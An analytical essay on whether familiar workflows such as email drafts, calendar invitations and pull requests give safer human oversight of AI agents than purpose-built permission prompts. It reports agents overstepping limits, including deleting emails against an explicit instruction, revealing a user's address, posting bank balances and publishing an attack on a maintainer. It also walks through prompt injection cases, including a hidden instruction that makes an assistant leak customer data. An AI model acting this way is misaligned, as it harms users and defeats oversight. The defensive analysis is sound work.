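# Familiar Human Workflows as a Security Strategy for AI Assistants

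## The claim, and how drafts, invitations and pull requests work as checkpoints

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools as well as producing text. It might read mail, create calendar events or change code, so its mistakes can do damage that a wrong answer on a screen does not. Its designers therefore have to choose checkpoints, the points at which its work stops and waits for a decision. Some designers place them in things people already exchanged before agents existed: an email draft, a calendar invitation, or a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes that others can inspect and accept or reject before anyone merges it into a project. They argue that people oversee these familiar workflows more safely than they oversee security controls made specially for agents.

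### What agents do, and how they go wrong

A chatbot answers when someone types to it. An agent uses the same kind of language model but runs in a loop, so it can take further steps while its user is doing something else (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, 2026). Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI offers a line of agents called "dots". OpenClaw, the most important agent for this topic, is older and open-source. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs on the user's own devices and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. By late August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a Singapore government case study, lists compiling research, drafting emails and coordinating schedules among its everyday uses. Programmers also have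 it open pull requests while they are away from their desks, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says that such agents "could be taken advantage of or decide to go beyond the scope" of their instructions. Agents go wrong in these two ways, and the second requires no attacker. Sataua's article describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse agreed to a pickup, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer turned up late at night. A few days later, the investor Shane Mac reported that an agent had posted his personal bank balances to his company's Slack in his name (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified*).

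An instruction to ask first does not reliably prevent this. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it (TechBriefly, 2026). Her instruction did not remove the agent's ability to delete mail, so the inbox was safe only as long as the agent complied.

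Agents are usually taken advantage of through prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in an email, web page or other material and wrongly treats it as instructions. The standard explanation is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In his example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do so. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it, and nothing inside it separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's data. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix the problem. He advises them to assume that a successful attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow, and to limit those tools with safeguards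 that don't rely on a language model.

Coding assistants can fail in both ways. In a guide to securing the agent, the identity company Auth0 describes an assistant that publishes private keys to "share context" for a fix, and one that follows an instruction planted in a bug report. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds that a hijacked coding agent could collect credentials from the machine it runs on and write them into a public issue or pull request. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents.

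### The coworker strategy

*OpenClaw Secure Implementation*, a 22-chapter guide from early 2026, states the strategy most clearly. The guide is documentation only, with no executable code, and it presents one philosophy for working with OpenClaw without claiming to define what OpenClaw should be. Its *Design Philosophy* chapter contrasts two ways of deploying an assistant. In the "plugin" model, the assistant works inside its user's own accounts with all of the user's access. In the "coworker" model, which the guide recommends, the assistant has the same position as a newly hired human assistant.

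OpenClaw Secure Implementation argues for familiar workflows in its closing chapter, *Capability Examples Within Constraints*. It says the operator (its word for the user in charge) already knows how to review a pull request, evaluate a drafted email and answer a calendar invitation, so the operator's competence "transfers directly" to supervising the assistant. If the operator has to learn a novel security model instead, the assistant "will be operated insecurely until that learning is complete". The design is meant to shorten or remove that period.

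According to the same chapter, the assistant inherits four security properties from the way people work with one another: separate identities, explicit delegation, reviewable output and revocable access.

Separate identity means the assistant has its own email address, calendar, GitHub account and service credentials, and never logs in as the human. OpenClaw Secure Implementation's *Identity and Account Separation* explains why. Under a shared login, nobody can tell from the records who did what, and an attacker who hijacks the assistant can reach everything the human can. An injected instruction also cannot make the assistant leak human credentials it does not hold. In Mac's case, an agent with its own Slack account could not have posted as him, but colleagues would still have seen the balances if he had let the agent read them.

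Explicit delegation means the assistant works only on what the operator hands over. A good record doesn't widen its access, since the guide treats every grant of authority as conditional. Reviewable output means work that a person can read and reject, with the assistant's reasons attached. Revocable access means the operator can disable the assistant's whole identity within minutes without losing the work or touching any personal account.

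Other users have come up with similar arrangements. 1Password, a password manager company, describes a customer who gave OpenClaw a dedicated computer, an email address and a password account "as if it were a new hire". The Behind the Craft writer lets his assistant view his calendar and has it send him invitations. Commercial products vary widely in how closely they follow this pattern.

### One request through three workflows

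Suppose a customer emails a software developer to report that a booking form shows the wrong time zone and asks for a call about it.

The assistant has no access to the developer's inbox, so the developer forwards this message to it. The assistant works out what the customer wants, drafts a reply, and notes its assumptions and anything ambiguous, perhaps that the customer never named the browser. The developer then sends the draft, edits it or throws it away. The assistant cannot send mail as the developer. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) gives ordinary users of Anthropic's assistant much the same advice, warning them against letting it send email without their approval. Forwarding does not filter out prompt injection, so the assistant would still read any instruction planted in the customer's message. Within this workflow, though, the result would be a strange draft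 that goes out only if the developer sends it.

For the call, the assistant creates an event in its own calendar, proposes a time and invites both the developer and the customer. The developer accepts, declines or reschedules from a personal calendar that the assistant cannot change. The developer therefore controls their own time but has less control over what the customer sees, because an invitation normally goes to everyone at once.

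The repair takes the most steps, which OpenClaw Secure Implementation describes in its *GitHub Collaboration Model*. The developer has set up a GitHub organization whose only members are the developer and the assistant, and only the developer has administrative rights. The assistant makes a fork of the booking software there, a separate copy that it can change without touching the original. It corrects the time zone in the fork and opens a pull request to the developer's repository, explaining the change. The developer reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and then merges the change, asks for another version or closes the request. The assistant cannot merge the change itself because it has no write access to the original. Open-source projects have long handled outside contributions this way, and the pull request leaves a permanent record of the proposal, the discussion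 and the decision.

A checkpoint of this kind controls only the actions that go through it. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, closed a pull request from an agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent then wrote and published a post attacking the maintainer's character, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The pull request let the maintainer keep the code out of the library, but the agent could also publish on the web without passing a checkpoint.

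### The purpose-built alternatives

The strategy competes with controls that engineers build specifically for agents. A permission prompt is a dialog in which the user allows or refuses one agent action. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) describes a setup in which each connection to an unlisted site waits at a gateway until the operator answers. A written policy states in advance which tools, files or sites the agent may use, and software refuses the rest. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that limits what the agent can reach, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, the exposure still depends on which tools, folders and network connections the user opens to it. An automatic action check is software that examines an action before it takes effect. GitHub's system for agent workflows, for example, holds back an agent's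 outgoing changes, including pull requests, for vetting.

The guide uses both families. Its design also puts the assistant in a virtual machine, blocks network access by default, caps spending and sorts tools into four grades of risk. So if people who followed the guide had few accidents, that alone would not show that the drafts and invitations were responsible.

### Three claims that evidence can test

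The argument from familiarity combines claims about learning, attention and structure, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The guide's claim about learning, which it states outright, is that people need no training because they have done this kind of checking before. If this is right, people on their first day with an agent should have a lower unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer approves) when they review drafts or pull requests than when they answer permission prompts. The claim can hold only for people who already have the skill. A pull request is itself a novel security model to someone who has never read a diff. OpenClaw Secure Implementation's *Operator Requirements and Failure Modes* also expects the operator to understand how credentials work, interpret alerts and logs, and carry out a shutdown, which people don't learn from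 answering invitations.

The case for preferring drafts to permission prompts depends on something like the claim that people pay more attention to a familiar object than to a security dialog, though the guide never quite asserts this. A reviewer who can read a diff but doesn't bother to will catch nothing. First-day performance is poor evidence for the claim. A better test would measure how often people approve unsafe proposals after weeks in which nearly every proposal was fine, and compare that with the approval rates experimenters have found for permission prompts. It is not obvious which way the result would go, since many people accept a meeting after a glance at the title.

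The structural claim is that nothing happens until the person acts. An unsent draft has no effect outside the checkpoint until someone approves it. Anyone can verify this by checking what the assistant's accounts permit, without studying human behaviour. Yue's instruction lacked this structure. The structure does not depend on the workflow being familiar, since NVIDIA's gateway holds back a connection just as GitHub holds back an unmerged pull request. If structure turned out to provide most of the protection, the guide's design could be safe for a reason that has little to do with what its operators already know.

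The guide argues for its design but reports no measurements, such as how many harmful proposals operators caught or missed. It also doesn't compare the design with an assistant that uses permission prompts. It explicitly requires an operator who understands basic security, can evaluate proposed actions and is willing to deny approval by default. It warns that the system "assumes competence and fails unsafe otherwise", and says that anyone who doesn't meet these requirements should not use it.

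Attention is one of those requirements, and the guide lists approval fatigue, in which the operator routinely accepts proposals without meaningful review, as a common failure. It says the operator should shut the assistant down once review has become "performative rather than substantive". This works only if operators notice that they have stopped reading carefully. OpenClaw Secure Implementation's *Positioning and Anti-Patterns* also rejects automatic approval of low-risk actions, arguing that it erodes the boundaries of review. The operator must therefore review trivial proposals as well as dangerous ones, which seems likely to bring the fatigue on sooner.

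## Theory: what carries over from a familiar task and what does not

The guide's claim that an operator's competence transfers to supervising an assistant is a claim about psychology. Transfer means carrying skills and expectations from a known task to a new one, and it can help or hurt. Security researchers have argued since 1975 that protection works better when it fits what people already do and think. Researchers who watched people learn their first word processors found that old habits also cause errors, some of which last.

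### The case for familiarity

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave eight principles for designing computer security. Under the last, psychological acceptability, the interface should be easy enough that users routinely apply the protection correctly, and the mechanism should match their existing picture of what they want to protect, because people make mistakes when they must translate that picture into a very different language. Someone who thinks "only Maria should get this" can check an email's recipient line directly, but would probably make a mistake if they had to express the same wish as a rule about mail servers.

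Neither part requires an old mechanism. A new control could satisfy the principle by showing what its user cares about, and a familiar one could violate it by leaving that out. Making protection routine also suits some tasks better than others. Locking a door is the same act every time, so it helps to do it out of habit, but someone who approves drafts out of habit is no longer reviewing them.

Ka-Ping Yee made the idea more specific in *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems* (2002), where he argued that the most natural way to do a task should also be the safest, since people take the easiest path. An email draft only partly meets this standard. Nothing is sent if the user does nothing, but once the user wants the reply sent, pressing "send" right away is easier than reading the draft first.

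Yee's *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004) added that software should infer permission from what the user designates. When someone picks a file in an "open" window, they show the program which file they mean, and the same choice can give it access to that file and no other. The user then doesn't have to answer a separate security question.

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), extended this from files to cameras, location, text messages and other resources. An app must leave space for a camera button that belongs to the operating system rather than draw its own, and pressing that button lets the app take a picture. The system has to ensure that each press comes from a user who intends to grant that access. The app cannot change what the button shows, and the button stops working if anything covers part of it. The button responds only after it has been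 fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds, so that it cannot appear under a finger just before a tap. The system also ignores clicks generated by software.

To test the design, the researchers collected 631 known security flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and found 70 that concerned access to resources that users own. The design would rule out 36 of the 44 in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. The researchers also reviewed 100 popular Android apps and judged that 95 could manage without full permanent access to any such resource.

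Their two surveys asked what access people expect apps to have. In the first, over 40% of 139 people wrongly believed that apps can read the clipboard only when the user pastes. This was the most common answer. In the second, 186 people looked at screenshots of real apps. Most thought that an app should not be able to use the camera, their location or text messaging until they pressed the relevant button.

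So the design fits what people expect and would close many security holes. But none of these tests counted harmful approvals, so they don't show whether people would grant fewer harmful permissions with it than with prompts. A familiar act protects people only if someone has built the system to behave as they expect. In the clipboard answers, people had formed a sensible expectation from something they did every day, and it made them feel safer than they were.

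The flaws the design leaves open are the ones most like prompt injection. It removes none of the six Chrome flaws in which an attacker exploits content that the user moves from one app to another, for instance by copying and pasting. The user's gesture is genuine in those cases, but the content is harmful. Roesner and colleagues treated what data passes through as outside their scope.

Their theory strongly supports one part of the coworker strategy, forwarding messages. When the operator forwards a message, the assistant gets only that message, much as the camera button gives the app one picture. Approving a finished draft is different because the assistant has chosen the words and the attachment, and the operator only agrees to them, perhaps without knowing everything that "send" covers. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, a later study of phone apps, made a similar distinction.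 It concluded that apps might not need a separate dialog for resources they use mostly in response to the user, but that background use should have its own authorization. The second conclusion is more relevant to agents because they do most of their work in the background.

Roesner has since studied the same problem in agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems. Five of them predict a policy from context, such as the user's request, instead of asking the user for one. This resembles inferring permission from what the user designates, except that the system relies on a prediction instead of a button click. A request such as "send Maria the figures" doesn't specify which figures, so the system has to guess. The paper also examines five commercial agents, which often left users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers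 that offered little transparency or control. The alternatives to familiar workflows therefore have serious problems too.

Put as an argument, the case for familiarity runs as follows:

1. People make fewer security mistakes with controls that match how they already think and act.
2. Drafts, invitations and pull requests match in this way.
3. Judging an agent's work takes the same skill as judging a person's.
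4. Therefore, people will supervise agents more safely through these workflows than through controls they have to learn.

The coworker strategy's weakest premise is that judging an agent's work takes the same skill as judging a person's. Saltzer and Schroeder did not need this premise, and neither did Yee, because they wrote about people controlling access, not reviewing a machine's writing.

### The case against

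Interface designers compare new things to familiar ones so that users have less to learn. UX Tigers, a site on interface design, explains that people understand a new thing by mapping it onto one they know, so presenting a screen as a "desktop" helps them form a working picture of it. In 1982, Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran criticised this practice in a short paper, *Analogy considered harmful*. They accepted that a comparison can get a single point across to a beginner, but they objected to reasoning from it in detail, because a computer's filing system works differently from a filing cabinet and someone who predicts its behaviour by thinking about cabinets will make mistakes. Halasz and Moran wanted beginners to learn an abstract model of the system instead.

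For an AI assistant, that model could be as short as two points: anything the assistant has read may have influenced what it wrote, and anything it can access may be in what it sends. People would not learn either point from years of reviewing colleagues' emails.

The best-known evidence comes from typists learning word processors around 1980, who often spoke of them as typewriters. To test whether this comparison affected what learners did, Douglas and Moran (1983) worked out which mistakes people should make if they carried typewriter knowledge over to a text editor, then looked for those mistakes in learners' performance. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Academies review from the 1980s, people quickly learned the actions that worked alike on both machines, but errors and pauses continued where the machines differed. The letter keys gave little trouble,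 but some learners expected the return key to move the text up the page, as Condon, Perry and O'Keefe recount in *Denotation and connotation in the human-computer interface*. The learners made the comparison themselves, though the designers had not intended it.

This is negative transfer, in which an old habit causes errors in a new task. The National Academies review also notes that a natural association can help until the same cue has to prompt a second response, when confusion may cancel the benefit. An agent's draft gives the reader the same cue as a colleague's draft but calls for some different checks. Blackwell (1996), in *Metaphor or Analogy*, saw a similar risk in LabVIEW, a programming tool for laboratories. Its diagrams look like flowcharts, but their lines show the movement of data rather than the order of steps.

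Habituation, the decline in attention to something seen repeatedly, is a separate worry. After people stop responding to one thing, they also respond less to similar things. Experimenters have measured the decline in attention to security dialogs. If habituation works the same way for email drafts, users will pay too little attention to even the first draft an agent writes, because they have already sent thousands of harmless emails that looked like it.

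The theory fits some parts of a draft better than others, though. Permission prompts and "send" buttons look nearly the same each time, but the text of a draft changes, and users have their own reason to read it because they want the reply to be right. They may keep reading the message long after they have stopped noticing the attachment icon below it.

The case against can also be set out in steps:

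1. People judge a new thing by habits they formed on whatever it resembles.
2. Where the two differ, those habits cause lasting errors.
3. An agent's draft differs from a colleague's in ways that matter for security.
4. An unfamiliar control would not set off the same habits.
5. Therefore, reviewers will miss dangers in a familiar-looking draft that they would catch with an unfamiliar control.

The claim most open to doubt is that an unfamiliar control would escape old habits. Blackwell cites studies in which students learning Scheme and SML, programming languages built from mathematical abstractions, made up their own concrete metaphors. People who see a new permission prompt will probably do the same and treat it like a box they already know, such as a cookie notice. Condon and colleagues point out that even Halasz and Moran's one example of a better approach, a "move" command applied to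 a directory "tree", uses two words that began as metaphors. Designers probably cannot stop users from making such comparisons, though they may be able to choose which one users make.

An unfamiliar control can also leave out where the data came from. A prompt to approve sending "bookings.xlsx" to a customer shows the user no more about the data's source than a draft does.

The claim about lasting errors, however, may understate the problem for security. Typists kept making errors even though they could see at once when they had pressed the wrong key, whereas a reviewer who misses a leak may never find out. Condon and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used complex interfaces very effectively without forming a coherent picture of how they worked. That is fine for getting work done, but it means that smooth daily use is little evidence that users understand the risks. Saltzer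 and Schroeder similarly noted that normal use does not reveal software flaws, because normal users do not try improper ways in.

Theory alone cannot establish how strong these effects are. According to Fadel, Mills and Siggard in *A Theoretical Model of Information Systems Analogical Learning*, it is still poorly understood how workers use their knowledge of an old system when they adapt to a new one.

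### A draft reply with an attachment

Suppose the customer who complained about the time zone now asks for a list of their bookings that the fault affected. Their message also contains a line of white text, invisible on a white screen, telling the assistant to put every other customer's contact details on a second sheet. The developer, who has given the assistant a copy of the bookings database for the repair, forwards the message. The assistant drafts a polite reply saying that the fault affected eleven bookings, and attaches a spreadsheet with the other customers' contact details on the second sheet.

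The developer now reviews the draft as if a colleague had written it.

| Question | An old habit? | Does the draft show the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it going to the right person? | Yes | Yes, in the recipient line |
| Is the tone right? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the facts right? | Yes | Partly; the developer can compare the number with the records |
| Where did the attachment's data come from? | Rarely | No; the file shows the data but not its source |
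| Did an outsider's text steer the author? | Almost never | No |

The recipient is correct, the tone is fine and eleven is the right number. Every old habit tells the developer to press "send".

A developer who opens the spreadsheet and looks at both sheets will find the problem. Many people know to do this because colleagues have always sent out files with forgotten columns and hidden sheets. So careful people can catch this particular attack out of habit. They would have more trouble if the hidden line had told the assistant to count three extra bookings, each worth a refund. The spreadsheet would then look ordinary, and the developer would have to recount the bookings from the database or notice the white text.

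The guide has the assistant document its assumptions, and a note on where the data came from would help with honest mistakes. It would help less against an attack, because the same model that followed the hidden instruction would write the note. Ordinary software could instead record which files and tables the assistant opened and attach that list to the draft. The list would be harder to falsify, but reviewing a draft with an access log is not quite the task the developer already knows.

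### The junior colleague

The claim that skill transfers rests on a comparison with a junior or newly hired employee. OpenClaw Secure Implementation argues that the usual limits on such a person's access make them "employable" rather than ineffective. This is a fair reply to the objection that a restricted assistant must be useless. The comparison is weaker support for the idea that people can judge an agent's drafts, because much of what makes a colleague's draft safe to skim is not in the draft itself.

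A colleague who has written careful emails for a year will probably write a careful one today, and has a reputation to protect. An agent's record is also evidence, but it supports narrower conclusions. An assistant that has handled a hundred booking queries well will probably handle the next ordinary one well, but its provider may change the model without changing its name, and one sentence planted in a message can change how the assistant handles it. Summer Yue's agent had earned its good record on a test inbox, under conditions that no longer applied on her main one. Reviewers of an agent's work also lose the cues they would get from knowing a human author.

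Liability carries over even less. An employee who leaks a customer list may lose their job, so they have a reason to check the attachment before the manager sees it. OpenClaw Secure Implementation describes shutting an assistant down as "routine, deliberate, and without stigma", which is sensible because operators will do it more readily if they find it easy. But stigma is part of what makes employees careful, and an agent has no career to protect.

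Giving the assistant its own account replaces only part of this. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and call it the "unit of accountability". An assistant with its own account is a principal in this sense, so the records can show that it wrote the draft. But the customers whose details leaked will want an answer from the developer, who sent the draft.

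The limited pace of human work also protects reviewers from overload. Suppose a junior colleague writes eight drafts a day and each takes three minutes to check. The reviewer spends 24 minutes a day on them. An agent could write eighty drafts in a day, which would take four hours to check with the same care. A reviewer who still spent only 24 minutes would have 18 seconds for each. The operator can restore the protection by limiting how many drafts the agent produces, but that gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

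A colleague also knows whom they work for. If a customer's email told them to attach everyone else's contact details, most would refuse or ask. Con artists do fool employees, but they usually need a plausible story, whereas a planted instruction may be enough to fool an agent. Someone who has reviewed colleagues' drafts for years has had little reason to wonder whether the author was following a stranger's instructions.

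The premise that both kinds of review take the same skill therefore seems to hold for mistakes a reader can see in the draft, but not for faults in how the draft was produced.

### What each side predicts

Both sides expect reviewers to catch a rude sentence or a reply to the wrong customer about as well in an agent's draft as in a colleague's, so an experiment that plants only such mistakes can't show which side is right.

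If competence transfers fully, experienced code reviewers should approve fewer harmful pull requests than newcomers, even when the harm comes from a planted instruction. If the critics are right, experience should help reviewers catch visible faults but do little for hidden ones. Experienced reviewers might even miss more hidden faults, since they may be quicker and more confident.

If the habituation argument is right, the unsafe approval rate should rise as reviewers see more harmless drafts, including drafts that people wrote. Giving the agent's drafts a distinct look should lower the rate, at least for a while. Defenders of familiar workflows can reply that the rate should rise more slowly than it does for permission prompts, because a draft contains something its reader wants to get right.

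The two sides also disagree about how much it would help to add a record of the agent's sources. If protection comes from the familiar form, the record should add little to a draft and might even distract reviewers from the checks they already do well. If missing information is the main problem, the record should reduce unsafe approvals about as much in a permission prompt as in a draft.

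## Design analysis: what each familiar checkpoint holds back

The arguments about transfer and habituation concern what a reviewer notices. Noticing a problem helps only if the harm has not happened yet, and that depends on how the checkpoint works. By the time a developer spots a password in a public pull request, someone else could already have copied it. An analyst can determine much about whether a checkpoint comes before the harm from product documentation and account permissions, without an experiment.

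### Five conditions

To protect people fully, a checkpoint has to meet five conditions:

1. The proposal is inert until someone approves it.
2. The reviewer can see everything that matters to the decision.
3. What the reviewer approves is what the system carries out.
4. The author cannot approve its own work.
5. Someone can undo the result if the approval was a mistake.

A checkpoint that fails one of these may still be worth having.

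The ratings below assume the coworker arrangement, in which the assistant has its own accounts and cannot send mail as the operator or merge code. Many products give the assistant more access, and they do worse.

| Condition | Email draft | Calendar invitation | Pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert until approved | Yes | No; guests usually hear at once | Partly; others can read it, and it may start automated jobs |
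| Reviewer sees what matters | Partly; the text but not its sources | Partly; the details but not the reasons | Partly; every changed line but not its effects |
| Approved version is carried out | Yes, if the operator sends it | Partly; the organizer can edit it later | Yes, if new changes cancel the approval |
| Author cannot approve | Yes | Only for the operator's own attendance | Yes |
| Result can be undone | No | Partly; the event but not what guests read | Partly; the code but not a leak |

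### Effects before approval

An unsent draft comes closest to having no effect on its own. Google says its Gmail connector, the software that gives an agent its mail tools, has the agent save a message to the drafts folder for the user to review and send from Gmail. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the drafting tool cannot attach files yet, so a hijacked assistant could not have used it to attach the spreadsheet of other customers' contact details. The assistant could still paste the details into the message, but the developer would be more likely to see them there.

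Meetings rarely get a draft stage. In the same guide, Google says agents can "Create draft emails, upload files, and schedule meetings". Guests usually receive invitations immediately, so an attacker could leak private data by having the assistant paste it into a meeting description and add an outside address to the guest list. The developer could decline the meeting, but the data would already have been sent.

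Designers could fix this by having the assistant invite only the operator, who then adds the other guests. A permission prompt could also supply the missing stage. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who lets the company's assistant, Claude, read a calendar freely but requires approval before it sends any invitation. A third option is not to let the agent schedule at all. Google (2026) announced "managing events" as a feature of its calendar connector, but the calendar permissions in its setup guide are all read-only, so an agent with only those permissions presumably could not create a meeting.

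A pull request has two kinds of early effect. Other people may be able to read it, and it may start automated jobs.

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes how GitHub's agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, opens a pull request, pushes its changes, and then asks for a review. In Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, the agent instead prepares its changes on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, and the user decides whether to open a pull request. Either way, the changes reach GitHub before anyone has reviewed them, and in a public repository anyone can read them. This is harmless if the agent only corrected a time zone, but it can expose a password that the agent copied into the code.

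GitHub's automated jobs, called workflows, often run tests on each proposed change. They may have access to passwords and the repository, so a harmful change could do damage when a test runs it, even if no one merges it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that, by default, GitHub treats its agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and no workflow starts until a person presses "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises reviewers to inspect the changes first, especially any to the workflow files.

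That button is a permission prompt, and the pull request is reasonably safe to open only because of this purpose-built control. Reviewers would like to see the test results before reading the code closely, but they have to click the button to get them. In March 2026 GitHub let administrators turn the button off, because waiting for a click delays the results. GitHub warns that turning it off may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or read its secrets.

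### What the reviewer can see

A diff shows every changed line, which is more than most controls show. GitHub also provides some of the background that an email draft lacks. According to GitHub's *Application card*, each of the agent's commits (saved sets of changes) links to the full log of the session that produced it. A reviewer can use the log to look up why the agent changed a file. The log is close to the access record that would help a developer judge a draft, although the reviewer has to follow the link to see it.

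A diff does not show what the code will do when it runs. It also doesn't show the contents of outside packages, so one added line may bring in thousands that the reviewer never sees. GitHub covers part of this gap with automatic checks that analyze the agent's code for vulnerabilities, compare new packages with a database of known flaws, and scan for passwords. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) reports that the checks now also cover agents from other companies, such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The checks are good at finding known kinds of flaw, but they can miss a change that refunds three extra bookings, because it may not contain any of those flaws.

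For email, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude's replies cite the messages, events and documents it used, with links to the originals where possible. These citations help a user who reads the draft in the chat window, but someone who later opens it in Gmail probably sees only the email, without the citations.

Permission prompts usually show less than any of these. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined the public documentation of 21 production agent systems and found that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. The prompts in ChatGPT Actions and in Manus, a general-purpose agent, give almost no context. Diffs and written plans give the user far more to judge by, but they accompany file edits and whole plans, while most prompts in daily use are for individual commands.

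This is a good reason to use pull requests, but it doesn't quite show that familiarity helps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a diff in its prompt when it asks to edit a file. If reviewers do better with that prompt than with a one-line command, either the extra information or their familiarity with diffs could explain it.

### From approval to action

Another advantage of drafts and pull requests is that the reviewer judges the finished work. Someone who presses "send" in their own mail program, for example, sends the words on the screen.

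Plan Mode is a purpose-built feature of Claude Code that Anthropic introduced because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. The agent shows its whole plan before it starts, and the user can edit and approve it. The user makes one decision instead of dozens, but approves a description of work that hasn't been done yet. Even if a plan to "update the booking form" is sound, the update itself could be harmful.

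The advantage disappears if the agent can change an item after the user reviews it. Anthropic's *Superhuman Mail* lists the tools in a connector for that mail program, including one that creates or updates a draft and another that sends it. Suppose a user reads a draft in the morning and tells the agent to send it in the afternoon. If the agent reads a malicious email in between, it might change the draft before sending it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and the usual remedy is to tie each approval to one exact version.

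If anyone pushes new commits after GitHub's AI reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub cancels the approval, "just like a human reviewer's", according to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). GitHub also signs its AI agent's commits so that people can verify that nobody has altered them since.

Calendar invitations are a looser checkpoint because the organizer can still change the description or the video link after a guest accepts, and the guest's calendar may update automatically. An assistant that organizes the meeting from its own account can make these changes until the meeting starts.

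### Who can approve

How much protection a mail draft provides depends on permissions that the user can't see in the draft. Google's connector leaves sending to the user. Claude's Gmail connector can also write drafts, but Anthropic lists tools for sending, replying to and forwarding messages as well. Claude asks before using those three by default, and on business plans the account's owners decide whether members can turn that confirmation off. TechRadar reports that users were divided over letting Claude send mail.

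Both products can save the same draft to the same folder, but the draft is a reliable checkpoint only with Google's connector. Claude's connector lets the agent send a message without leaving a draft to review, so the protection comes from a permission prompt. It can also create filters, the standing rules Gmail uses to sort incoming mail. A filter that hid every message from the bank would do lasting harm, and the user would not discover it by reviewing drafts.

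Michael and Roesner tested how well such prompts work. For each chatbot, they set up a new account, connected it to a Gmail address made for the study, and asked for an email under each available setting. Claude created a draft without asking, even though its drafting permission was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that the action required no approval, and when they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

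A purpose-built control failed here, but little direct harm could follow because the familiar form, a draft, does nothing until someone sends it. The test shows that a setting called "Needs approval" can leave the decision to the model, though it does not show that Claude would send mail unasked.

ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. Michael and Roesner found that it opened Gmail freely, while ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed permission to do so. An agent using a browser that is logged in to Gmail can click "send" itself, so saving an email as a draft doesn't prevent the agent from sending it.

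GitHub separates author from approver more strictly. Its cloud agent can push to only one branch and never directly to the main version of the code. If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked the agent for the work cannot give one, so another reviewer must. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the same restriction. Without it, a programmer on a team that requires review by a second person could have the agent write a change and then approve it alone.

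The rule depends on having a team, but in the two-member organization that OpenClaw Secure Implementation recommends, the developer assigns, reviews and merges the work, so there is nobody else to notice when the reviews become careless.

On GitHub, AI can now help approve code changes as well as write them. In late August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its AI reviewer could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Days later, it allowed administrators to count the AI reviewer's approval toward the required number. This setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. If they turn it on without such limits, one Copilot product could apparently write a change and another could supply one of the required approvals.

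Whether this violates the fourth condition depends on how independent the two products are. Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another is circular, because an attacker who can manipulate one may be able to manipulate the other in the same way. The AI reviewer reads the pull request's title and description as well as its code, so an instruction planted in any of them could reach it. A second model may still catch the first one's ordinary mistakes. GitHub advises people to use the AI reviewer to supplement human reviews, "not to replace them".

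An agent with its own account can also end up acting through an employee's. Organizations can give Claude Tag, a version of Claude for teams, a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. But for that account to reach mail or calendars in Google Workspace, Anthropic has the administrator name a user for it to impersonate. If that user is a real employee, the agent acts in the employee's mailbox and no longer works like a coworker with a separate account. An administrator could avoid this by creating a user just for the agent.

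### Undoing the result

The email draft works very well as a checkpoint before approval, but it offers the least protection afterwards. "Undo send" features only delay a message for a few seconds, after which it can't be recalled. Muse could not take back Matt Robb's address once the buyer had it. An assistant can cancel a meeting, but the cancellation sends the guests another message and does not erase what they read in the first one.

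Code changes are easier to undo, because developers can reverse a merge and the record shows exactly what to reverse. But they cannot recall a password someone has already copied, or undo refunds the faulty version has already paid.

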